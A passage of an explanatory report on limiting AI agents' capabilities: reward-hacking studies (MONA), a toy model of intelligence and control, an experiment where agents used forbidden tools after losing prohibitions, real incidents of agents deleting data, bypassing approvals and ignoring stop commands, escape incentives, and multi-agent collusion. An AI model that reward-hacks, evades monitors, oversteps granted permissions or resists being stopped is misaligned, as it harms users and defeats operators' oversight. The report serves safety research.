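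Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model had to write ten tests for a program and then the program itself. It got one reward for correct tests and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then a poor program that passed them. It earned a high reward, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had held back. The model trained with MONA earned less reward but wrote better programs.

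In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the rewritten text. The researchers made up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model learned not to mention it, but described the same finances more favourably for some nationalities than for others, and used that difference when deciding on the loan. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the score of the model trained with MONA hardly changed. The MONA model scored about as high as a model could without using nationality, but lower than the ordinarily trained model had before the swap.

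The third setting was a simple grid world where the agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the task when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one of the boxes and collect the reward twice, whereas the MONA agent pushed in one box as intended. When the researchers added noise to the overseer's estimates, the MONA agent needed a longer planning horizon to do the task reliably, but over a range of horizons it still did so without blocking the camera.

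The lower rewards in the first two settings were no loss, because the extra reward came from cheating. But the method can also prevent an agent from learning excellent strategies. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts first took for a mistake and later admired. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move, because an overseer would not have approved of it in advance. They developed the method for systems whose plans people can no longer judge, and they don't recommend it for current systems, where they would rather improve monitoring.

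MONA requires that the overseer not base approval on results. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish the loan task and used the copy's score as the approval, the agent again learned to pass along nationality. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that listed the expected answers. Shorter steps make cheating easier to spot but leave more of the planning to the overseer.

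MONA restricts what is rewarded during training, but leaves the trained agent with the same tools and much the same ability to plan. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking but doesn't guarantee that the agent won't do it. In Bostrom's terms, MONA is closer to motivation selection than to capability control.

### Intelligence, knowledge and control

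If an operator can restrict an agent's thinking, its knowledge or its actions, it would help to know which of these restrictions protects most. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, argues that limits on intelligence matter least. Luuk divides an agent's competence, meaning its ability to affect the world, into three parts:

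$$IKC + KC + C$$

$I$ is intelligence, meaning how well the agent chooses which ideas to test. $K$ is the knowledge it can use, and $C$ is control, roughly the size of its action space. Each ranges from 0 to 1. The first term represents new discoveries, the second represents following known procedures, and the third represents what the agent can do with its access alone. For example, an agent with the authority to shut down a power grid can do great damage without being clever or well informed.

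Control is the most important factor in the formula by construction. The formula can be rewritten as $C(1 + K + IK)$, so halving control always halves the total. Reducing intelligence from 1 to 0 lowers the total by at most a third, even if the agent has complete knowledge. Luuk describes the formula as an accounting device, not a measured law, so it helps explain his view but isn't evidence for it.

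### The speed-up from intelligence

Luuk offers a separate calculation of how much faster a more intelligent agent makes discoveries. Suppose an agent has a pool of hypotheses to test, and a fraction $r$ of them are productive. With probability $\beta$, which represents its intelligence, it picks the best one. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of picking a productive hypothesis is then

$$p(\beta) = \beta + (1-\beta)r$$

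If every test takes the same time, the more intelligent of two agents is faster by a factor of $M$, its value of $p$ divided by the other agent's.

Take intelligence levels of 0.9 and 0.1. If a tenth of the hypotheses are productive,

$$M = \frac{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = \frac{0.91}{0.19} \approx 4.8$$

If half of the hypotheses are productive, the factor is $0.95/0.55 \approx 1.7$, because the less intelligent agent often succeeds by luck. As productive hypotheses become very rare, the factor approaches $0.9/0.1 = 9$ but never exceeds it.

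Luuk uses this to argue against a fast takeoff, in which a superintelligent AI gains overwhelming power within days or weeks. Intelligence gives a large advantage only when most hypotheses are wrong, but in the physical sciences, sorting right hypotheses from wrong ones usually takes slow experiments. An agent can be nine times faster than a very slow process and still be slow.

### Simulated delays

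Luuk then simulated agents that search among 100 real hypotheses, some of which they can test only after confirming others. Most scenarios added useless hypotheses to the pool. A test took 1 unit of time in the digital scenarios and 100 in the physical ones. In two scenarios, ten hypotheses that many others depended on also needed authorisation, which made those tests take 20 times as long in the digital case and five times as long in the physical case. The table gives the average time over 100 runs for an agent to make all the progress it could.

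| Scenario | Known at the start | Time at intelligence 0.1 | Time at intelligence 0.9 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly complete knowledge, no useless hypotheses | 70% | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Nearly complete knowledge, many useless hypotheses | 70% | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 10% | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital with authorisation | 10% | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 10% | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
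| Physical with authorisation | 10% | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

In the digital scenario, authorisation delays reduced the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. That agent wasted few tests, so waiting for permission took up most of its time, and it became almost five times slower. The less intelligent agent already spent much of its time on useless hypotheses and became only 1.6 times slower. Luuk concludes that such delays are especially effective against very intelligent agents.

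But the same table also supports limiting intelligence. In the digital scenario, the delays raised the more intelligent agent's time from 10.5 to 51.5. Reducing its intelligence to 0.1, with no delays, would have raised it to 90.3. The difference is even larger in the physical scenario, where the delays raised the time from 979 to 1,846 and lower intelligence would have raised it to 8,753. A smaller speed-up means that the two agents are closer in speed, but it doesn't show that the faster one is safe.

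Luuk anticipates this objection and replies that if an AI improves itself very quickly, nobody could reduce its intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge also have time to work. This is a good argument against making a running system less intelligent, but a weaker one against training a less capable model in the first place. Luuk adds that limiting intelligence leaves the other two terms of the formula in place, and repeats Bostrom's warning that a stunted system is less useful.

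The evidence about knowledge is also mixed. Luuk reports that agents took longer when they knew less at the start. But in the main results, both agents finished the digital scenario, where they started with 10% of the knowledge, slightly faster than the second scenario in the table, where they started with 70%. The scenarios differ in other ways, so this comparison can't show how starting knowledge affects speed. Luuk mentions a cleaner test in which less knowledge did slow the agents down, but doesn't give the figures.

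All of this comes from a toy model by a single author, Luuk, who says it is not an empirical model of deployed AI systems. The result depends most on the assumption that intelligence helps an agent choose a test but can't make the test faster. A very capable agent might design an experiment that settles many questions at once, or build a better instrument. Luuk replies that new instruments need testing too, but accepts that later experiments could then become much faster. The simulation leaves this out. Bostrom thought a superintelligence might work out a great deal from very little evidence. Luuk answers that reasoning still needs confirmation, and points to the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected in 2012.

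The simulated delays are also perfectly reliable, since no agent can get around them or persuade anyone to approve a request sooner. Luuk argues that good institutions can come close to this by requiring several people to approve an important action through separate channels, so that deceiving one of them isn't enough. The argument is weakest for purely digital work, where tests take almost no time and an agent could act before anyone responds. Luuk therefore recommends adding physical steps, such as a hardware key that a person must use before a large financial transfer goes through.

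## Why limits weaken an agent without making it obey

The delays in Luuk's simulation slow an agent down whatever it is trying to find out, so they would hold up the search for a vaccine as much as the search for a poison. This leads to the main objection to limits, which is that they make an agent less effective without changing its goal or making it more willing to follow instructions.

### The argument in steps

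Let $\Pi$ be the set of all policies, or rules for picking the next action, that an agent could follow. Every kind of limit removes some of them. Without a tool for sending mail, the office assistant can't follow any policy that involves sending it. If a blurred camera makes two situations look the same, the agent can't follow a policy that treats them differently. A cap on computation removes policies that take too much reasoning, and filtering the training data removes those that depend on facts the agent can't find elsewhere. The remaining policies form a smaller set, $\Pi_L$.

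Now take any goal $G$, and let $J_G(\pi)$ measure how well policy $\pi$ serves that goal on average. Every policy in $\Pi_L$ is also in $\Pi$, so

$$\max_{\pi \in \Pi_L} J_G(\pi) \;\le\; \max_{\pi \in \Pi} J_G(\pi)$$

As with Blackwell's theorem on coarser observations, the best achievable result can fall or stay the same, but it can't rise, whatever the goal.

The limit changes the agent's available policies $\Pi$ but not its goal $G$. An agent that chose the best policy for its goal before the limit will choose the best remaining policy for that goal afterwards. If its goal differed from the operator's, the limit gives no reason to expect the difference to disappear.

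The argument makes three assumptions. The first is that the rest of the world treats the limited agent as it treated the unlimited one. An assistant that wants to know everyone's salary gains if the company takes away its sending tool and then feels safe enough to give it access to the salary folder. The second is that the agent is good at finding its best policy, since a weaker agent may do better with fewer distractions. The third is that the agent's goal is already settled. A limit during training can influence which goals a model ends up with, as MONA's restriction on rewards is meant to do, so the argument applies most clearly to an agent that has finished training.

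### A cropped camera

Suppose an AI agent controls a robot arm that sorts parcels from a conveyor belt into two bins, one for glass and one for everything else. With the full camera picture, the agent identifies 95% of the parcels correctly. The operator then crops the picture to leave out the people working beside the belt. This also cuts off part of some labels, and the agent now identifies only 80% correctly.

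An agent that shares the operator's goal tries to put every parcel in the right bin, and its success rate falls from 95% to 80%. An agent with the opposite goal tries to put every parcel in the wrong bin, and its success rate also falls from 95% to 80%. The operator sees these results:

| Parcels in the right bin | Full picture | Cropped picture |
|---|---|---|
| Agent shares the operator's goal | 95% | 80% |
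| Agent has the opposite goal | 5% | 20% |

Cropping the picture makes the operator's results 15 percentage points worse with a cooperative agent and 15 points better with a saboteur, but it doesn't change which bin either agent aims for.

If the operator thinks there is a 10% chance that the agent is a saboteur, the expected share of parcels sorted correctly is $0.9 \times 95\% + 0.1 \times 5\% = 86\%$ with the full picture and 74% with the cropped one. Cropping raises the expected share only if the agent is more likely than not to be a saboteur, and in that case sorting by coin toss would be better than using the agent with either picture.

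The example is symmetrical because both agents need the same thing from the camera, but many limits are more selective. A filter that stops the confidential price list from leaving the company ruins a plan to leak it and hardly affects replies to suppliers. This is consistent with the inequality, under which no goal can gain from a limit but some can lose more than others. An operator who chooses a selective limit removes policies based on their idea of harm, but the agent's goal still determines which of the remaining policies it follows.

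### Good behaviour under a limit

Limits also affect what an operator can learn about an agent. Suppose the operator of the sorting arm initially thinks that the agent is equally likely to be cooperative or a saboteur, and that a saboteur would never pretend to cooperate. If the agent sees the full picture, one parcel in the right bin raises the probability that it is cooperative from 50% to 95%. If it sees the cropped picture, the probability rises to 80%. If someone covers the camera completely, either kind of agent can only guess, and the probability stays at 50%. The operator would almost certainly detect a saboteur within a hundred parcels with either picture, but could never do so with the camera covered.

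The general rule is Bayes' theorem, which for this purpose looks like this:

$$\frac{P(\text{obedient} \mid \text{complied})}{P(\text{disobedient} \mid \text{complied})} = \frac{P(\text{complied} \mid \text{obedient})}{P(\text{complied} \mid \text{disobedient})} \times \frac{P(\text{obedient})}{P(\text{disobedient})}$$

If an agent can't break a rule, it complies with probability 1 whether or not it is obedient. The first fraction on the right is then 1, and the operator's odds don't change. This is why the company learned so little from six months with the price list behind a working filter. The company would learn more if the assistant sometimes had a real chance to send the list, but then the list might leak.

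### An experiment with missing prohibitions

An experiment can avoid this dilemma by giving an agent a forbidden option that has no real consequences. *The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) did this with five language models in simulated workplaces with only simulated tools.

In one task, a company's software update has failed. The operator asks the agent to plan how to restore an earlier version, but forbids it to carry out the plan. If a trial of the plan fails, the agent should report this and wait for the person in charge of releases. The trial fails, and a new tool becomes available that would restore the earlier version at once.

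Long tasks produce more text than an agent's working context can hold, so the software around the model often replaces the older text with a summary. Ying and colleagues let the agent read all of its instructions in some runs, while in others the summary kept the objective and progress but left out the prohibitions. They also varied whether the forbidden tool became available and whether the task was urgent. They used six tasks and repeated each combination five times with each model, for a total of 1,200 runs. They counted a violation only if the agent did something unauthorised and it took effect.

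| Prohibitions in view | Forbidden action available | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0% |
| Yes | Yes | 9.3% |
| No | No | 0% |
| No | Yes | 55.0% |

Each row covers 300 runs. The zeros were inevitable, because an agent can't violate a rule when no forbidden action is available. They therefore aren't evidence of obedience, although 300 runs without a violation would normally suggest a true rate below about 1.3%. Without the prohibitions, the same models committed violations in more than half of the runs where they could.

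The zeros also hid large differences between the models. When no forbidden action was available, neither glm-5.3-flash nor minimax-m2.7 committed any violations. When one was available and the prohibitions were missing, glm-5.3-flash committed violations in 38% of runs and minimax-m2.7 in 83%. Urgency had a smaller effect. It raised the overall violation rate in that condition from 49% to 61%, though minimax-m2.7 committed violations slightly less often under pressure.

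Ying and colleagues then tried ten new tasks, such as handling refunds and suspending abusive accounts. Every run was urgent, made a forbidden action available and left out the prohibitions. Violations occurred in 62% of 250 runs, but there were none when the researchers repeated the runs with the original instructions in view. On the four tasks used to test whether summarising itself was the problem, a summary that kept the prohibitions led to no violations in 100 runs, whereas one that omitted them led to violations in 87%.

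An agent can't defy a prohibition it has lost, so the 55% and 62% don't measure disobedience. The runs with the prohibitions restored are better evidence about obedience, because the agents could have used the forbidden tool and didn't. But they obeyed only while the prohibition was in front of them. An agent has to know its rules to obey them, and a limit on what it remembers can remove those rules while leaving all its tools in place. The company that wipes the office assistant's notes every evening could cause this problem. Ying and colleagues recommend storing prohibitions, stopping conditions and the scope of the task separately, so that no summary can drop them.

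In the first six tasks, agents still broke the prohibitions in 28 of the 300 runs where the prohibitions were in view and a forbidden action was available. The published totals imply that all 28 violations came from one task, in which the agent had to recover a lost file using only its own team's resources and report failure if the documented steps didn't work. Two of the models never broke this rule while they could see it, but the other three broke it in 28 of their 30 runs. Obeying in this task meant giving up, whereas in several others the agent could ask for permission to continue. That may explain why the violations were concentrated in this task, though one task is too few to be sure.

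The experiment doesn't show how often agents lose their instructions in practice, because the researchers deliberately removed the prohibitions. At least one shortened summary also described the forbidden option as available, which may have encouraged the agent to use it. Still, developers currently have trouble keeping agents within scope. OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after internal tests. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the tests showed that the model had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within its users' limits.

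### Incidents in real use

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied failures outside the laboratory. They searched two public databases of AI incidents, checked 950 candidates against the original reports, and kept the 695 in which a deployed system failed in its dealings with people. They sorted these into 12 kinds of failure, and one incident could belong to several. They also separated incidents in which a person took part in each step from those in which the system took the lead. These five kinds have the most to do with limits and obedience:

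| Failure | Incidents | Person involved in each step | System took the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| System went beyond what the user had delegated | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| User couldn't easily pause, redirect or constrain it | 81 | 45 | 36 |
| Failure was visible, but too late to stop | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| Permission for one purpose spread to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Attempt to stop it or hand over to a person failed | 42 | 25 | 17 |

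Going beyond what the user had delegated was the most common of the 12 kinds, but this category is broad enough to include an image tool that lightened a student's skin when she asked for a more professional headshot. The counts also depend on what journalists and the public chose to report, so they don't measure how often agents fail.

Wang and colleagues noticed that users who regained control generally did so from outside the interaction, though they did not count what ended each incident. In one case, neighbours called the police, who unplugged a smart speaker that was playing music at two in the morning. In another, an agent ignored its user's commands to stop deleting her email, and it had deleted more than 200 messages by the time she got to her computer and shut the program down. Companies ended some problems by disabling a feature or capping the length of a conversation.

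These cases support limits, since cutting off power or access worked after instructions had failed. But people often applied the limit only after the damage, and existing rules also failed. A coding agent deleted a company's database during an explicit freeze on changes, which relied on the agent's obedience. Another agent took over an engineer's elevated access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes, which put an online service out of action for about 13 hours. The approval rule was a real limit, but it didn't cover an agent acting with the engineer's permissions.

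All 12 kinds of failure occurred whether or not a person took part in each step. Wang and colleagues conclude that giving an agent less autonomy changes the form of a failure but doesn't prevent it. The evidence for this is weak, as they partly acknowledge, because they derived the categories from a set of incidents, 65% of which involved little autonomy. The form of a failure can also matter a great deal. A journalist asked an agent to find cheap eggs, and it bought a dozen for about $31. If the agent had only been able to report what it found, the same misunderstanding would have led it to list eggs instead of buying them.

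### When no harmful option remains

That agent would not have needed to be obedient about purchases, because it couldn't have made any. Ying and colleagues call an action unsafe if the agent can carry it out but its operator hasn't authorised it. If a limit removes every such action in every state the agent can reach, the agent can't exceed its authorised scope, whatever its goals.

An operator may be satisfied with less than obedience. Suppose that no policy in $\Pi_L$ can cause more than some tolerable amount of harm, $H$. Then the agent can't cause more than $H$, even if it chooses the worst policy on purpose. This is the best reply to the objection that limits don't change goals, because it works even if every step of that argument is correct. The agent may still have a harmful goal, but the best remaining policy for that goal is no longer very harmful. When checking that harm stays within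 $H$, the operator has to count harm from authorised actions too.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith writes in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* that an AI goes rogue (roughly, seeks power in ways its developers don't want) when it prefers its best rogue option to its best cooperative one. Developers can therefore try to prevent this by changing the AI's motives or its options, which depend partly on its capabilities.

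To control those capabilities, developers first have to know what they are. The simplest test is to ask the AI to perform a task. But the AI may fail for a mundane reason, such as a badly designed test, or fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Carlsmith suggests also predicting what an AI should be able to do from its training data, its other skills, and known patterns in how abilities grow with scale. Developers could then aim for some capabilities and avoid others, or remove unwanted ones by unlearning.

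The method does not work for superintelligence. Carlsmith uses the word for a system vastly better than humans at every cognitive task, so a developer who limits it to human level at persuasion or hacking no longer has a superintelligence. He thinks the central difficulty is that such a system might find strategies that people could not think of or recognise. In the notation above, nobody could check that every policy in $\Pi_L$ was harmless, because nobody could list the policies that mattered.

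Carlsmith still considers capability restriction important, mainly because he expects less capable systems to do much of the work of making superintelligence safe. He calls effective capability control "clearly key" for those systems. Even a superintelligent system's hacking ability, relative to the weaker AIs defending against it, may matter. He concludes that restricting options is most promising for earlier systems, and that superintelligence will probably require a mature science of controlling motives as well.

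He also points out that partial success can help by changing an AI's incentives. Suppose an agent values a successful escape from its operator's control at 100, a failed attempt at 0 and continued cooperation at 40. It will try to escape only if its chance of success is above 40%. If limits reduce that chance from 50% to 30%, it will cooperate, though its goals will be unchanged, as the argument predicts. The operator might mistake this cooperation for obedience, but it would end as soon as the agent saw a better than 40% chance of escaping.

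An operator who relies on limits also has to know that they work. Siddiqui and colleagues consider it a critical open problem to certify that a model lacks a capability and hasn't just failed to show it in tests. Limits on tools are easier to verify than limits on knowledge or skill. An engineer can read the list of tools and check which addresses the mail tool accepts, but nobody can yet list everything a model knows how to do.

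### Using the delay

Even a limit that eventually fails may gain time. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13* raises the worry that limits only stall a superintelligence, partly because an unrestricted AI will overtake the controlled one as soon as somebody else is less careful. The guide compares capability control to slowing down AI research, which helps while people look for better solutions but isn't a solution itself. It also suggests that this view may be too gloomy, because with the right methods a controlled AI might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its operators' goals, or might at least help people reach a more stable situation.

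In a later essay about restraining AI development as a whole, Carlsmith argues mainly that delay is valuable because safety work takes time. This is true even if AIs do most of the work, because it still matters how long they have. But restraint that stops nearly all AI research would also stop the safety research it was meant to make time for. And a single developer that slows down to work on safety gains only as much time as its lead over competitors allows.

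Carlsmith also answers the worry about less careful rivals. In his example, two countries could race to build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other does and 10% if neither rushes. If the other country rushes, you have a reason to rush too. But if it holds back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so you may well prefer to hold back. A rival who doesn't believe in the danger might rush anyway, and Carlsmith accepts that mutual restraint would then fail.

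The same reasoning applies to a single agent. While the filter protects the price list, the company could run a copy of the assistant in a simulated office, as Ying and colleagues did with their models, and see whether it follows instructions when it appears able to break them. The results would be better evidence of obedience than six more months without a leak, although an agent that recognised the simulation might behave well only there. If the company uses the time only to grow more trusting of the assistant, it will be no better prepared when the filter fails.

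### Firm limits alongside alignment

The replies so far treat limits as a substitute for obedience or a way to gain time until people can rely on obedience. Siddiqui and colleagues go further and argue that capability control should be a goal in its own right, even for a model whose alignment training has gone well. Alignment means making a model follow human intentions and values, and what these require depends on the situation. An explanation that is appropriate in a classroom may be illegal elsewhere. Attackers exploit this by presenting a harmful request as an educational one. Siddiqui and colleagues want some behaviour to be impossible in any context, such as giving detailed instructions for making a human pathogen more lethal.

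One objection is that a perfectly aligned model would need no such limits, because it would refuse whenever refusing was right. Siddiqui and colleagues reply that relying on alignment alone leaves no backstop when it fails. This is convincing for existing models, whose alignment is imperfect. It is less convincing for a perfectly aligned model, which might know when to doubt that a request came from a classroom. But even a perfectly aligned model can't always tell a biology teacher from someone posing as one, because it can lack information, so a firm limit protects against a model's ignorance as well as its bad judgement.

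Another objection is that knowledge in a large model is so interconnected that nobody can remove the dangerous parts without damaging the rest. Siddiqui and colleagues concede that perfect removal is difficult, but think it worthwhile to make a dangerous capability harder to recover, because most attackers have limited resources. The earlier results on filtering are consistent with this, since filtered models took longer to retrain but could still be retrained eventually. This reply is about people who misuse a model, and it applies less directly to an agent with a harmful goal of its own, which may not have the same limits on its resources.

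Siddiqui and colleagues also define capability control more broadly than this report defines a limit. They include instructions in a model's prompt and training that teaches a model to refuse. Both depend on the model's cooperation, and they admit that prompts are easy to bypass and that refusal training mostly suppresses a capability. The case for firm limits is strongest for controls outside the model, such as a rule in banking software that blocks a payment whatever the model requests. They say such controls can sometimes provide a guarantee, which no amount of alignment training can currently do.

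### The version of the argument that survives

Limits can still make an agent safe. An agent that can only return a list of egg prices can't misuse the journalist's money, whatever its motives. A limit can also make a disobedient agent behave less badly, because it can change which option best serves the agent's goal.

A limit protects only against the harms it puts out of the agent's reach, and only while it keeps them there. For all other harms, the operator still depends on the agent's disposition. Good behaviour under the limit is little evidence of that disposition if the agent had no real opportunity to misbehave. Such a record is therefore a poor reason to give the agent more freedom, although people find clean records persuasive.

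This matters most when the agent improves. The set $\Pi_L$ depends on the agent's reasoning as well as its tools, so it can grow without anyone loosening a restriction. Suppose the company gives the office assistant a more capable model and leaves every permission unchanged. The old model may have been unable to work out salaries from pension contributions and department budgets, but the new one can. A limit that used to be complete now has a gap, and the old model's good record can't be used to predict what the new one will do with that gap. An agent can similarly gain new options by working with other agents.

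## How several agents can undo the limits on each one

A multi-agent system is a group of agents that exchange information or affect one another's results. Companies build such systems partly to save money, since a cheap specialist can do routine jobs instead of an expensive general-purpose model. Dividing the work also lets an operator limit each agent to the few files and tools it needs. But agents that work together can get around limits that hold for each of them alone, so an operator who checks them one at a time may approve a group that can do things no member was supposed to do.

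### Pooled observations

In the earlier example of the robot arm that separates glass parcels from the rest, cropping the camera picture lowered the agent's accuracy from 95% to 80%. Suppose the operator now uses three agents, gives each a picture cropped in a different way, and lets them vote on every parcel. Each agent is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two of them are right is

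$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

With five agents, the majority is right 94.2% of the time, so voting undoes nearly all the effect of the cropping. The mathematics goes back to the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters are independently right more than half the time, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

Real agents often make the same mistakes. Suppose that on 15% of the parcels, the important part of the label lies in a strip that every crop removes, and all the agents get those parcels wrong. On the rest, each agent is independently right about 94% of the time. Each is still right on 80% of all parcels, but voting helps much less:

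| Agents voting | Independent errors | With the shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 84.2% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 84.8% |
| Very many | close to 100% | close to 85% |

*Odds Law* (2026) proves the general result. Let $S$ stand for the circumstances that all the agents share, and $p(S)$ for each agent's chance of being right in those circumstances. As the number of agents $n$ grows,

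$$P(\text{majority wrong}) \to P\big(p(S) < \tfrac{1}{2}\big)$$

which is 15% for the parcels. A shared difficulty that only lowered each agent's accuracy to 60% would not impose such a floor, because a large enough group would still usually vote the right way.

The same paper estimates how many independent voters a group is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\gamma}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the correlation between the agents' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents are always right or wrong together. The shared blind spot makes $\gamma$ about 0.71. By this measure, five agents are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than about 1.4. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) derives the same limit and concludes that adding agents doesn't by itself make a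 majority more reliable.

Language models share many errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of its questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models that share a developer or base architecture. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) reports that even a crowd of human forecasters often does only modestly better than a randomly chosen member.

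This is partly reassuring for an operator who wants to hide something, because copies of one model that look at the same blurred picture will gain little from a vote. But agents don't need a vote if they can try each answer and see whether it works, as they can with a password. They then need only one right answer, and in the Colombian test at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

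Agents gain more from working together when they see different things. Suppose the office assistant could work out a salary from certain documents. If the company divides those documents among several agents, each may be unable to work out the salary alone, but they can do it by exchanging notes. An operator who tests for leaks by training a model to predict the hidden variable should therefore give that model everything the group can see.

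The same goes for limits on information and computation. In the example of the lock with 1,024 settings, an agent with three bits of information was unlikely to open it on the first try. Four such agents can identify the setting if their bits together cover all ten that are needed. One agent with twenty guesses will probably fail, but 52 agents that divide the settings among themselves will open the lock, because together they have $52 \times 20 = 1{,}040$ guesses.

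### Combined permissions

Suppose the company replaces the office assistant with two agents. The records agent can open the company's files but can't write to anyone outside. The mail agent can write to suppliers but can't open files. Neither can leak the confidential price list by itself, and neither has all three parts of the lethal trifecta.

The mail agent needs invoice details to answer suppliers, so the company lets the two agents exchange messages. The records agent can now copy the price list into a message, and the mail agent can forward it. The company granted every permission involved, and each was reasonable. In symbols, let $o_r$ and $o_m$ be what the records agent and the mail agent observe, and let $a_m$ be what the mail agent does. Before the company connected them, the mail agent's policy $\pi_m$ could use only its own observations. Afterwards it can also use a message $\mu(o_r)$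 that depends on the files:

$$a_m = \pi_m(o_m) \quad \text{becomes} \quad a_m = \pi_m\big(o_m,\, \mu(o_r)\big)$$

The mail agent's tools are the same as before, but what it sends can now depend on files it isn't allowed to open.

Neither agent needs a harmful goal for this to go wrong. A supplier's message might contain an injected instruction to ask for current prices. If the mail agent passes the request on, the records agent receives it from inside the company and may treat it as routine. A rule that checks each agent's tool calls separately may not block any of them.

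The company could keep the connection but limit what the records agent can send through it. If the agent can only return an eight-digit invoice number, each message has at most $10^8$ possible values, or about 26.6 bits. A price list of 100 kilobytes contains 800,000 bits, so the agents would need about 30,000 messages to pass it on, even with the most efficient encoding. At 50 messages a day, that would take about 600 days. The limit protects a long document well, but not a short secret such as a four-digit PIN, which would fit into one message.

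A company can also connect two agents by accident. If both can edit the same calendar, each can leave text there for the other, even if nobody thinks of the calendar as a communication channel. And if developers later train agents on one another's output, subliminal learning could pass on a preference even through messages containing only numbers.

### Groups that exceed their members

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, warn that a group of agents may overcome limits that make its members safe, such as a narrow field of work or a lack of long-term planning and memory. They compare this to the actor-critic method, a standard design in reinforcement learning. The actor chooses actions by their immediate evaluation and the critic only evaluates, but together they can learn to plan far ahead. Similarly, the training method MONA no longer prevented multi-step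 cheating when the overseer based its approval on later results.

Hammond and colleagues also imagine a chemistry workflow in which one system plans research, another predicts the properties of molecules, and a third makes new chemicals. If somebody connects them so that each result guides the next attempt, together they might design dangerous compounds that none could design alone. Hammond and colleagues called such scenarios quite speculative, and in early 2025 they knew of no case in which a group of advanced AI agents had acted as a collective agent in this sense.

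In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that an artificial general intelligence might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally intelligent. Agents would pass each task to whichever member had the right skill or tool. The group could then get around its members' specialised training data, restricted tools and limited context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) without anybody loosening these limits on training, action and computation.

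Their example is a financial report. One agent searches for news and company filings, another extracts the figures, and a third runs code to find trends. A coordinating agent hands out these tasks and writes the summary. Together they can produce an analysis that none of them could produce alone. A single agent with all the same tools could presumably write the report too. The example shows that a group can recover abilities an operator has divided up, which is enough to defeat a limit, but it is much weaker evidence that general intelligence will emerge from many narrow agents.

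A patchwork would also be hard to recognise, because there would be no single system to test. Tomašev and colleagues think it could form gradually, or suddenly if somebody introduced a better way of distributing tasks. They suggest watching for tasks that a group of agents can solve but no single member can, and for clusters of agents that communicate heavily and persistently.

Some evidence from real models supports this concern. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) found that people can misuse a combination of models even when each model is safe by itself, so testing models individually isn't enough. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a two-week laboratory study of agents with shared channels, found that unsafe practices spread from one agent to another. And according to METR's *Brief independent investigation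 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another in July 2026, about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone.

The July incident makes the concern much less speculative than it was in early 2025. But isolating the agents was itself a limit, and it failed. The incident is therefore evidence about what agents can do once they are in contact, and weaker evidence about agents that an operator has successfully kept apart.

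### The game of Chicken

So far, limits have made each agent weaker, and the group has made up for it. When agents have different goals, a limit can also make an agent stronger. The single-agent argument excludes this possibility because it rests on the assumption that the rest of the world treats the agent as it did before, but other agents may treat it differently once it is limited.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. Each can swerve or drive straight on. Each wants the other to swerve, but both want to avoid a crash. In this version, the first number in each cell is the red driver's score and the second is the blue driver's:

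| | Blue swerves | Blue drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Red swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |
| **Red drives straight** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

Red and Blue each do better by swerving if they expect the other to drive straight. If nothing settles who gives way, they might each choose at random. When each swerves a third of the time, neither can gain by swerving more or less often, and each scores about 1.7 on average.

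Now suppose someone removes Red's steering wheel and Blue sees it happen. Red can only drive straight, so Blue can score 1 by swerving or 0 by crashing. Blue swerves, and Red scores 5, the highest score in the game, because it lost the option to swerve.

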